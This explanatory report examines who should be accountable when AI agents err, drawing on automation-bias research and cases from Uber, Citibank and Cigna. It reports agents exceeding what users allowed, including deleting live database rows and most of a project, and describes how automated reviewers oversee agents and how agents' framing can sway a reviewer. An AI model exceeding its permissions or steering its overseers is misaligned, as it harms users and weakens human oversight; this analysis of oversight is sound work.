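The case against naming people is that the blame can fall on someone who may have had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the person.

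One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes and took much of the blame, although they were acting on a display that someone else had designed badly.

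An approval gate can easily produce this result. It records the desk employee's name and the time on every refund she releases. There is no equally clear record of the decisions to have one approver for 400 actions a day and to leave the fare rules off the screen. When the directors look into a bad refund, the easiest fact to find is therefore that she approved it.

The problem is harder when the nearest human really is at fault. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. US investigators considered this the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor oversight of its drivers. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever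 its self-driving system was in control, and it had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some responsibility, since watching the road was the job. But Vasquez had not designed that job, and a company that assigns one person to watch a machine that nearly always works should expect their attention to wander.

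### When is it fair to hold someone accountable?

One can work out an answer by asking what the person would have needed in order to prevent the harm. There seem to be four conditions:

- **Authority.** The company's rules allow the person to refuse what the agent proposes, without needing permission and without being punished for slowing things down.
- **Information.** The person can see the facts that would reveal the mistake, from a source other than the agent.
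- **Time.** The person has long enough to look at those facts.
- **Power to stop.** The software obeys when the person says no.

People easily confuse authority with the power to stop an action. Crane had complete authority at PocketOS, but he could not have stopped the deletion of the database even if he had been watching, because it took only nine seconds. An employee may also have a working "reject" button but lack the authority to use it freely, because her supervisor complains whenever she does.

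Time is the easiest of the four to check. If comparing a proposal with the booking and the fare rules takes three minutes, reviewing all 400 of the agent's daily actions would take 20 hours. An approver with an eight-hour shift can review only 160 of them, so the company cannot fairly blame her for not reviewing the other 240.

If one of the conditions was missing, responsibility should move to whoever could have supplied it. The head of customer operations decides how many people work on the desk, so the head is responsible if the approver had too little time. If the head asked for a second approver and the directors refused, the directors are responsible. Blame then moves up the company, rather than down as it does in a moral crumple zone.

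People may learn to excuse their mistakes by saying they lacked something they needed. A partial remedy is to expect them to report a missing condition when they notice it. An approver who tells the head that she cannot read the refunds properly has met that expectation. An approver who says nothing for six months has a weaker excuse, though it still has some merit if the last person to complain lost their job.

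A more serious objection is that these conditions are too generous. Mills points out that firms and individuals remain accountable even when some of a model's behaviour is outside their direct control. A good argument for this is that managers who were accountable only for what they controlled might prefer to control as little as possible. A ship's captain, by contrast, answers for a collision that happens while they are asleep, so they have a strong reason to train the crew and choose the night watch carefully.

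This argument applies to people who can get more control or refuse to proceed. The head of customer operations can demand better tests, lower the refund limit, or tell the directors that the agent is not ready. The desk employee can do none of these things, so making her accountable for the agent's general behaviour would give her an incentive to improve it but no means of doing so. The conditions for holding an approver accountable should therefore be strict, and a senior owner should answer for failing to secure them.

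### Naming the approver or naming a senior owner

The travel company already records who approved each refund, and it may be tempted to treat that record as sufficient. The two roles differ in what the person can see and change:

| | Approver on the desk | Senior owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | One proposed action and the facts on the screen | Totals, complaints, samples and near misses |
| Can change | Whether this action runs | Staffing, limits, the supplier, and whether the agent runs at all |
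| Can fairly answer for | Releasing a refund that the screen showed to be wrong | A desk without enough time, or a warning that nobody followed up |
| Cannot fairly answer for | An error that the screen hid | One slip by a trained approver who had enough time |
| Sensible consequence | Feedback or retraining, and perhaps other work | A lost bonus, or removal from the role |

Naming the approver lets other employees ask her, as someone who knows the case, why she released the payment. Her record may also show that she needs training. Some experiments suggest that being accountable may make her check more carefully, but it doesn't give her more time to do so. She also sees one refund at a time, so it is hard for her to notice that 60 refunds share the same mistake, especially if a colleague approved half of them.

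A senior owner, such as the head of customer operations, may see that refunds have risen by £2,160 a day without knowing which fare rule the agent misread, and will never catch an individual payment before it goes out. Senior owners can also more easily say "I was not aware", unless the company has made finding out part of their job.

If a company can name only one accountable person, it should name the owner, who can appoint and equip approvers. Most companies can name both an owner and an approver, provided they ask them different questions. After a wrong refund, the approver might have to explain what she saw on the screen and why she released the payment. The owner would have to explain why the agent proposed the refund, how many similar ones went out, and what has changed since.

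People whose own agents spend for them have to act as both the desk employee and the head of customer operations. Banks such as Citi expect customers to monitor an outside agent, and customers can usually stop it by withdrawing its access. But someone who learns of a purchase from the next morning's bank statement didn't have the information or time to prevent it and, unlike the desk employee, has nobody more senior to pass the problem to.

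## Do accountability and second approvers make people check better?

Even with enough time and information, an approver can catch a wrong refund only if she checks it. Experiments suggest that people check an automated system more carefully if they know beforehand that they will be held accountable for their accuracy. A second approver usually helps less than one would expect, because each person may leave the checking to the other, or both may make the same mistake. Most of this evidence comes from simulated flights and control rooms, but the task is fairly similar to approving refunds because the machine is usually right and the person can detect its errors by checking another source.

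### Answering for accuracy

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes the simulated flight her group used in several experiments. Students followed a moving target with a joystick while they watched some gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when something needed a response and what to do. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

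A student in this setup can make an omission error, by missing a problem that the aid did not announce, or a commission error, by following a wrong instruction from the aid. An approver at the travel company makes a commission error if she releases £140 when the fare rules on her screen allow £104. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and nobody at the desk notices, that is closer to an omission error.

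Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effects of accountability on students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who did not have to answer for anything. Students who had to answer for their speed, or for how well they followed the target, did not improve in the same way.

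A company can hold its approvers accountable without getting better checking. If the supervisor at the travel company asks only about the length of the queue, the approver is accountable for speed and has a good reason to release refunds without opening the fare rules.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that most such experiments were short and usually had the researcher present as an authority figure, whereas an approver works for months, often with no manager nearby.

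Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting their data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, so expecting an interview may have changed how people played. But the other group's belief that nobody was collecting their data could also explain some of the difference, and sharing resources in a game is very different from catching errors.

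### Pilots who felt accountable

Students have little at stake in a simulated flight, so professional pilots are a useful comparison. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of highly automated aircraft airline-style flight scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance.

The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt they had to answer for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier summary of the research programme, reports the same pattern among both students and pilots.

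One explanation is that professional pilots already expect to answer for a flight, so an experimenter's demand adds little. Another is that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, so the feeling might not cause the checking. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it did not assign the feeling at random. The null result probably matters more for a company, which can tell an approver she is accountable but cannot make her feel it.

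In another experiment in Skitka's report, students who thought the automated aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors. Among the 39 students who used the aid, the correlation was 0.66, which is high for this kind of research. Again, this does not show whether the belief or the errors came first. A student who had followed the aid all session might well say afterwards that the aid was responsible.

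### When people protect themselves instead

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the wider psychological research, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how people reached their decision, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

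The timing of accountability matters because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. If the head of customer operations asks an approver about a refund a week after she released it, the approver will probably look for reasons why it was right. An approver who knows on Monday morning that the head will ask about ten of that day's refunds can still change her mind about them.

Accountability to someone whose views are known creates a different problem, because people can just agree with that person. Suppose everyone at the travel company knows that the head hates complaints. An approver can protect herself by releasing every generous refund, even when the fare rules don't allow it. If the head hates losing money instead, she can reject anything doubtful and let the customer argue. In both cases accountability affects her decisions, but it may not make them more accurate.

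*Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study by Brown, observed account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

A review of research on accountability at work by Hall (2015) lists further bad effects from earlier studies, including flawed performance evaluations, wasted resources and more age stereotyping. According to the review, accountability can also either weaken or strengthen cognitive biases. These findings make it hard to defend a general claim that accountability improves decisions. The effect seems to depend a lot on who will question the decision-maker and what they will ask about.

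### The process or the outcome

A company can hold an approver accountable for whether a refund turned out to be right (the outcome) or for how she decided to release it (the process).

When the agent is usually right, outcome accountability is a poor guide to how well approvers check, although customers and directors care about the refund rather than how it was checked. If 3 of the 60 daily refunds are wrong, an approver who releases all of them unread will be right 57 times, or 95% of the time. A colleague who checks every refund properly might still release a wrong one because someone entered the wrong ticket type in the booking system. If the company looks only at that refund, the careful approver will look worse than the careless one did on most refunds.

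Under process accountability, the head would treat the two approvers differently. The head could ask each of them which fare rule applied and where she had found it, even for refunds that turned out to be correct. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of experimental research for managers, describes the benefits psychologists have found in this approach, but argues that the research has blind spots. One danger at the travel company is that approvers learn to produce evidence of checking. If the software records whether an approver opened the fare rules, she may open them every time without reading them any more often than before.

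There is also evidence that process accountability sometimes has very little effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. This made them less confident but changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached their judgments.

This may be consistent with the result from students in the flight simulation. The students could avoid a commission error by looking at a gauge, so almost any extra effort was likely to help. In a harder judgment task, people may already be doing their best, and having to explain themselves gives them no new information. If so, process accountability should help more with checking a refund whose correct amount is on the screen than with checking a message that might mislead a customer, but this is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways.

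The travel company could reasonably use both. It could ask the approver how she checked a few randomly chosen refunds, and look at outcomes over hundreds of refunds, where luck matters less. The written reasons that some gates require could help with the questions about process, if someone reads them.

### Accountability when the adviser is an AI

Two papers from 2026 look at people taking advice from AI. Neither varies accountability itself, but both come close to it.

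*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or decline to. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated their willingness to decline, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on their accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

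Rewarding accuracy made people rely on the AI less and override it more often. The paper compares this with the effect of accountability in the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The comparison is plausible because both give people a reason to care about being right, but a reward does not require them to explain their decisions. Rewarding accuracy also requires someone to know the correct answer. The researchers had an answer key, but the travel company may never find out that a customer received £36 too much.

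These experiments suggest that people who have AI advice in front of them seldom say "I don't know", and an approval screen with only "approve" and "reject" gives an unsure approver no way to say it. A third button that passes the refund to someone else might help, though unsure approvers might not use it.

The other paper, *Unveiling the hidden layer* by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports a single experiment in which 200 people classified prices with the help of an AI. The researchers showed some of them an explanation of each recommendation and measured how often people abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced this kind of mistake. But they also led people to trust the AI's competence more and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and people who did so made the mistake more often.

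The study measured people's sense of responsibility instead of changing it, so it has the same weakness as the correlation among Skitka's students. Still, the two results agree, though they came nearly three decades apart and involved very different machines. They are a reason to be careful with the agent's explanation on the approval screen. A fluent explanation could help the approver spot a mistake, but it could also make her feel that the agent has already taken care of the decision.

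### What a second checker should add

If one accountable approver still misses errors, the obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose the agent proposes 100 wrong refunds and each approver catches half of the errors she sees. The first approver stops 50 and the second stops 25 of the remaining 50, so a quarter of the errors get past both.

That multiplication is correct only if the two approvers' mistakes are independent, meaning that the second is just as likely to catch an error the first has missed as any other error. There are several ways for this to go wrong:

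| Situation | First approver stops | Second approver stops | Wrong refunds still paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches half, independently | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Half the errors are easy and half are hard | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Each catches a quarter fewer because the other is there | About 38 | About 23 | About 39 |
| Both have the same blind spot | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In the second row, each approver catches 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, so either one alone would still catch half of all errors. The first approver stops most of the easy errors, which leaves the second with mostly hard ones. The second catches only 9 more because errors that are hard for one person to see are usually hard for the other too. This can happen even if the two never talk, don't trust each other and both check carefully.

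In the third row, the two people's mistakes are still independent, but each person tries less hard. The loss is greater when the approvers are good. Suppose an approver catches 8 errors in 9 when she works alone, but a quarter fewer, 6 in 9, when a colleague also checks. Two such people each miss 1/3 of the errors and together miss 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. They stop 8 in 9, the same as one of them working alone, even though the company pays for both.

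### Two people watching one machine

Skitka directly tested the effect of a second checker with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch for problems while doing two-digit multiplications. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The pairs did no better than people working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had checked as well as a person working alone, and their mistakes had been independent, the pairs would have followed only about 1.8 wrong instructions. The multiplications may explain part of the shortfall, though a second approver in an office will usually have other work too.

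The same experiment tested cheaper remedies. Telling people that they must check the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their commission errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each instruction. This is discouraging for any company whose written policy tells approvers to check carefully. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how people come to make them did help. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

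Skitka did not measure how much each person checked, so her results cannot show whether people in pairs relied on each other. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), with 36 people in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. An automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could click to see the raw data behind each report. Some worked alone, while others shared this task with a partner behind a partition and knew that the researchers would evaluate only the team's performance.

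People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, compared with 85 for people with a partner. The gap grew over the 48 minutes, as people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

Psychologists call this social loafing. Cymek and colleagues cite a theory that people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect it to matter. One diligent person could have checked nearly every report, so each partner could reasonably think the other's checking made their own less necessary. When both think this, neither does the checking that the other is relying on.

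Together, the two partners checked 125 different reports, 11% more than one person alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few participants that is weak evidence that there was no benefit. Two people working independently would have covered about 137 reports if each had checked 112, and about 120 if each had checked 85. The real pairs covered slightly more than 120, so their checks overlapped no more than expected by chance. This suggests that the shortfall from 137 came from reduced effort.

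The automated system made no errors in that experiment, so there were none to catch. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that did include failures. People who worked in pairs and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When people in pairs expected individual feedback afterwards, they checked about as much as those working alone, and the pairs did better than single people.

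This is probably the most useful result for a company with two approvers, because it connects the second approver with accountability. If the travel company reports only how many wrong refunds the desk as a whole stopped, it recreates the condition in which the second person added nothing. It should tell approvers in advance that it will report each approver's own catches and misses to her, and then do so.

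The partners in Cymek's experiments worked at the same time and could not see each other's decisions, whereas in most approval gates a manager sees a request after an employee has approved it. The employee may be less careful because a manager will look later, and the manager because an employee has already looked. The experiments did not test this arrangement, which gives each person a more specific reason to relax. On the other hand, a manager who approves alone at the end may feel more responsible than an anonymous partner does.

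Adding still more people could make checking worse. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. A second or third person still improves the result, but larger teams lose the benefit and eventually do worse than one person.

### Citibank's three approvals

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send some lenders about $7.8 million of interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. After three people approved the payment, the bank also sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole outstanding loan three years early.

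*Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit federal appeals court's decision in the case, describes how this happened. A few lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay interest to all the lenders on the same day. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. The employees then had to direct the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank.

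Citibank used what it called a "six-eye" procedure for such payments. Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, the maker, entered the details. Arokia Raj, the checker, reviewed them, and Vincent Fratta, a senior manager, gave the final approval. Ravi and Raj worked in India for the contractor Wipro, while Fratta worked for Citibank in Delaware. In principle, this is a strong form of separation of duties because it spans different ranks, employers and continents.

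To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to enter the wash account in three separate fields. All three people believed that filling in only the field labelled "principal" was enough, so Raj and Fratta thought the incorrect entry was correct when they reviewed it. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. Because some money was supposed to leave, the warning was consistent with their mistaken belief.

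This is the last row of the table, where the second approver stops nothing. Social loafing may have played some part, but it isn't needed to explain what happened. Raj and Fratta could have examined the screen for an hour and still approved the payment, and a fourth person with the same belief would have approved it too. Accountability would not obviously have helped either, since the procedure already tied a named person to each step. Accountability can give people a reason to look harder, but they also need to know what a mistake looks like.

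A different kind of check might have worked. Revlon had sent Citibank only the money for the interest. If the last screen had shown that $7.8 million had come in and about $900 million would go out, Fratta would not have needed to understand the three fields to spot the error. Software could also have compared the two amounts and held the payment.

Citibank discovered the transfer the next day and asked for the principal back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep it, because Revlon was in such trouble that shares of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of face value. In February 2021 a district court ruled that these lenders could keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who are paid a debt by mistake.

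The Second Circuit vacated that judgment on 8 September 2022 and sent the case back. It held that the rule did not protect the lenders, because they had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. By then, Citibank had been in litigation for two years over a payment that a better screen might have stopped.

### Making the second check different

Individual feedback should help when two approvers know how to find an error but leave the work to each other, as in Cymek's experiments. When approvers share a false belief, as in the Citibank case, they need to be given different information or asked a different question.

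At the travel company, one approver might check the refund against the fare rules while the other compares the total refunded on the booking with the total the customer paid. Ideally, the second approver would decide before seeing the first one's answer. Even if both misunderstand the same fare rule, comparing the totals could still reveal a duplicate refund. But it would not reveal a refund of £140 instead of £104 on a £200 ticket, so splitting the work leaves only one person looking for some kinds of error.

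A second AI agent built on the same model as the first, like Claudius's manager in Anthropic's shop, may not be an independent check either. A different model might have different blind spots, but if both models read the same outdated copy of the fare rules, they can still agree on a wrong refund.

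## Why do people approve without checking?

An approver can know the fare rules, expect questions about her decisions, and still release a refund without looking at it. In 2026 Anthropic measured how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, do something similar, and most approved a plainly dangerous action. They probably had several reasons, and a company that blames only laziness will miss most of them.

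### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

By default, Claude Code used to require users' approval before it ran commands, such as one to delete a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most of these approval requests with an automated reviewer, an AI model that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Before making the change, Anthropic tested how well people did the same job.

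For a coding study, 1,053 professional testers were hired through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

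Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the reviewer, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed. They were therefore least useful where the reviewer needed help, and two approvers have the same problem when they find the same errors hard to see.

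Suppose 8 (2%) of the 400 actions the travel company's agent takes each day are wrong. If the approver caught 13.6% of these errors, she would stop about one a day and release the other seven. She might catch fewer, because at 72 seconds per action she reaches her fiftieth after an hour. If she caught 17% of the errors in the first hour and 5% after that, she would stop about one every two days. These figures are only an illustration, because the catch rates come from coding and the study doesn't show that people approve refunds in the same way.

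### How far to trust the result

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might check more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, so it is hard to say whether they checked more or less carefully than people do in their own work.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding is also unusual because programs can check its outputs and its errors surface quickly. A programmer may therefore click "approve" expecting a later test to catch any mistake. The approver at the travel company doesn't have that reason to skip checking, because an overpaid customer may never complain, but she also gets less feedback that could teach her to be careful.

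The fall from 17% to 5% also needs some caution, because people who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the beginning. Unless Anthropic chose the moment of the swap at random and compared similar testers, some of the decline could reflect differences between testers rather than changes in how each tester behaved.

A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A tester who rejected every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones but finished no work. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers rejected. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test of the reviewer, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user allowed. Anthropic admitted there that switching to the reviewer was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action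 carefully.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was defending a change to it, so outside replication would help. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" does not keep them safe. But he notes that the reviewer still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

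Even with these reservations, 13.6% is very low. If the true rate for careful professionals were three times as high, they would still miss more than half.

### Is a 97% approval rate a bad sign?

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are for harmless commands that anyone should approve, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether people check them. Anthropic thinks the rate suggests that many users click through by reflex, which may be true.

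At the travel company, 8 of the 400 actions were wrong, so a perfect approver would approve 98%. An approver who never looked would approve 100%. One who rejected 12 correct actions and approved all 8 wrong ones would approve 97%, the same rate as Claude Code's users.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a larger task. Some rejections may reflect a mistake the user caught, but people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. Still, the rejections show that users of the same product can read a request and disagree with it when requests are fairly few and describe something they care about.

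Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated reviewer. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

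### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often it appears without consequence. This effect, called habituation, is the most obvious explanation for the drop after 50 requests, because by then a tester had seen the same box dozens of times and every previous click had been fine. Tiredness would produce a similar drop, and the study can't separate the two. The difference matters to a company because a break helps a tired approver but may do little for one who has learned that the box never signals a problem.

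Many users go further and stop the requests from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. Nearly all of them had a rule that allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

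In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions be approved automatically, often through "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"). One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could tidy up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

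These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because people who post about an agent are more likely to have lost something. Failures of the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than the model's own mistakes (168) or the user, though many reports were counted more than once. But the 80 cases suggest that some tired approvers remove the gate when they can, rather than keep clicking.

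### Trusting the agent's answer

Habituation can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a system proposes despite signs that it is wrong, can affect a person's decision on the first request. Students in Skitka's study showed this bias when they followed wrong instructions from an automated aid even though accurate gauges were in front of them.

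People approve without checking partly because of the order in which they see things. In a review of research on oversight, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval gate always shows the agent's decision first. The approver at the travel company sees "£140" before she has looked up the fare rule, so she starts from that figure and asks whether anything is wrong with it. If she had started from a blank box, she would have had to work out £104 herself.

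Mitchell and colleagues also describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and are usually right, so people keep using them until one fails.

A human approver usually sees the agent's explanation along with the proposed action, and may be persuaded by it. Anthropic's automated reviewer offers some indirect support for this. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When its engineers tried including the agent's messages and the results from its tools, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went too far. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the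 agent's framing. The test doesn't separate those two effects, and the reviewer is a model rather than a person.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that this could get worse over time. Developers often train and evaluate models using signals from users, including whether they approve. If tired approvers accept whatever sounds fluent and developers count each approval as a success, training could unintentionally favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop and do not show that it has happened.

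### Errors are rare

If 2% of the agent's actions are wrong, the approver sees 49 correct ones for each mistake. If she spends 72 seconds on each action and misses nothing, she finds one error an hour. If that error is a refund £36 too high, the hour may cost the company about as much as it saves. An approver who skims is therefore responding fairly sensibly to her experience, though checking is worth much more if the next error is a £5,000 transfer to the wrong account.

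Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. When a system seldom needs intervention, the person supervising it becomes passive and loses track of what it is doing. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The Uber safety driver in Tempe had this kind of job, and Anthropic's testers did too on a smaller scale, as each met only one planted command in a whole session.

Improving the agent makes the approver's job harder. If its error rate fell to 0.5%, two of the 400 daily actions would be wrong, and even a perfect approver would find only one every four hours on average. A real approver would probably become less attentive and catch a smaller share of the errors.

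The company is still better off with a more accurate agent, because two errors a day with nobody checking are better than eight with an approver who catches one, if the errors are equally serious. The danger is that the company keeps counting the approver as a safeguard when it decides what else the agent may do. For example, it might raise the refund limit to £5,000 because a person approves every payment, when that person has stopped catching errors.

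### The request hides the consequence

Sometimes the approver reads the request carefully and still can't tell what she is approving. Uninformative approval requests were a factor in 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

In one example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The agent asks permission to run a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, changes the word and searches the file for the result. A programmer could work out what the code does, but probably wouldn't do so for the hundredth request of the day.

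Short requests can be just as bad. A programmer who approves "python3 setup.py", a routine command for installing software, authorises whatever somebody has put in the file setup.py. The request is accurate and complete, but the programmer can't tell from it what the command will do.

The travel company would have the same problem if the screen showed "Run refund tool: booking 48213, fare class Y, code 7". The approver couldn't tell from that whether the refund was correct. She would have to open the booking to find the amount, and she might stop doing so after 30 refunds that all turned out to be correct.

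This cause doesn't explain Anthropic's experiment very well, because the planted commands were meant to be clearly dangerous to anyone who read them. A clearer screen helps people who look at it, but most of the testers seem not to have read the text closely enough for its clarity to matter. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that making requests both clearer and less frequent might work better than doing either alone, although Anthropic did not test this.

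### Losing the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight.

The travel company's desk staff used to calculate refunds themselves. They knew that one airline's fee depends on the date of purchase because they had once got it wrong and taken a call from an angry passenger. After a year of approving the agent's figures, they may remember only that something about that airline was odd. An employee hired after the agent arrived never learned the fee rule, and could check every refund diligently and still miss an error in that fee.

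This cause has the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that report weaker critical thinking and fading skills among people who rely on AI, and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who use it to write essays. Much of this evidence concerns people who hand a task to the AI rather than people who approve its actions. A single coding session, like the one in Anthropic's study, is too short to show any loss of skill.

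Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a plan with many steps. That seems right, but feedback may matter more than the number of steps. People learned to doubt search results partly because they sometimes followed a bad one and discovered the mistake. An approver who releases a refund that is £36 too high usually doesn't discover the mistake, so she has little chance to learn from it.

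### Pressure for speed

Each check delays something that somebody wants. A programmer using Claude Code gets dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, often in the middle of a task, and each one stops the agent until the programmer answers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of agents want the task finished but are also supposed to be the safeguard against the agent doing it badly. Understandably, they usually put finishing the task first.

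An approver at a company may not care personally whether a refund goes out, but a supervisor who watches only the length of the queue puts her under the same pressure to approve without checking.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had pain in his bones, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed it. Cigna, the American health insurer that managed his employer's plan, refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the refusal letter.

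In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna denied some claims. Software called PxDx checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a medical director for denial. Former employees said these doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one of them said.

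Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending a minute on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of roughly 16 full-time doctors over two months. The former executive who developed the system said that reviewing claims individually would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

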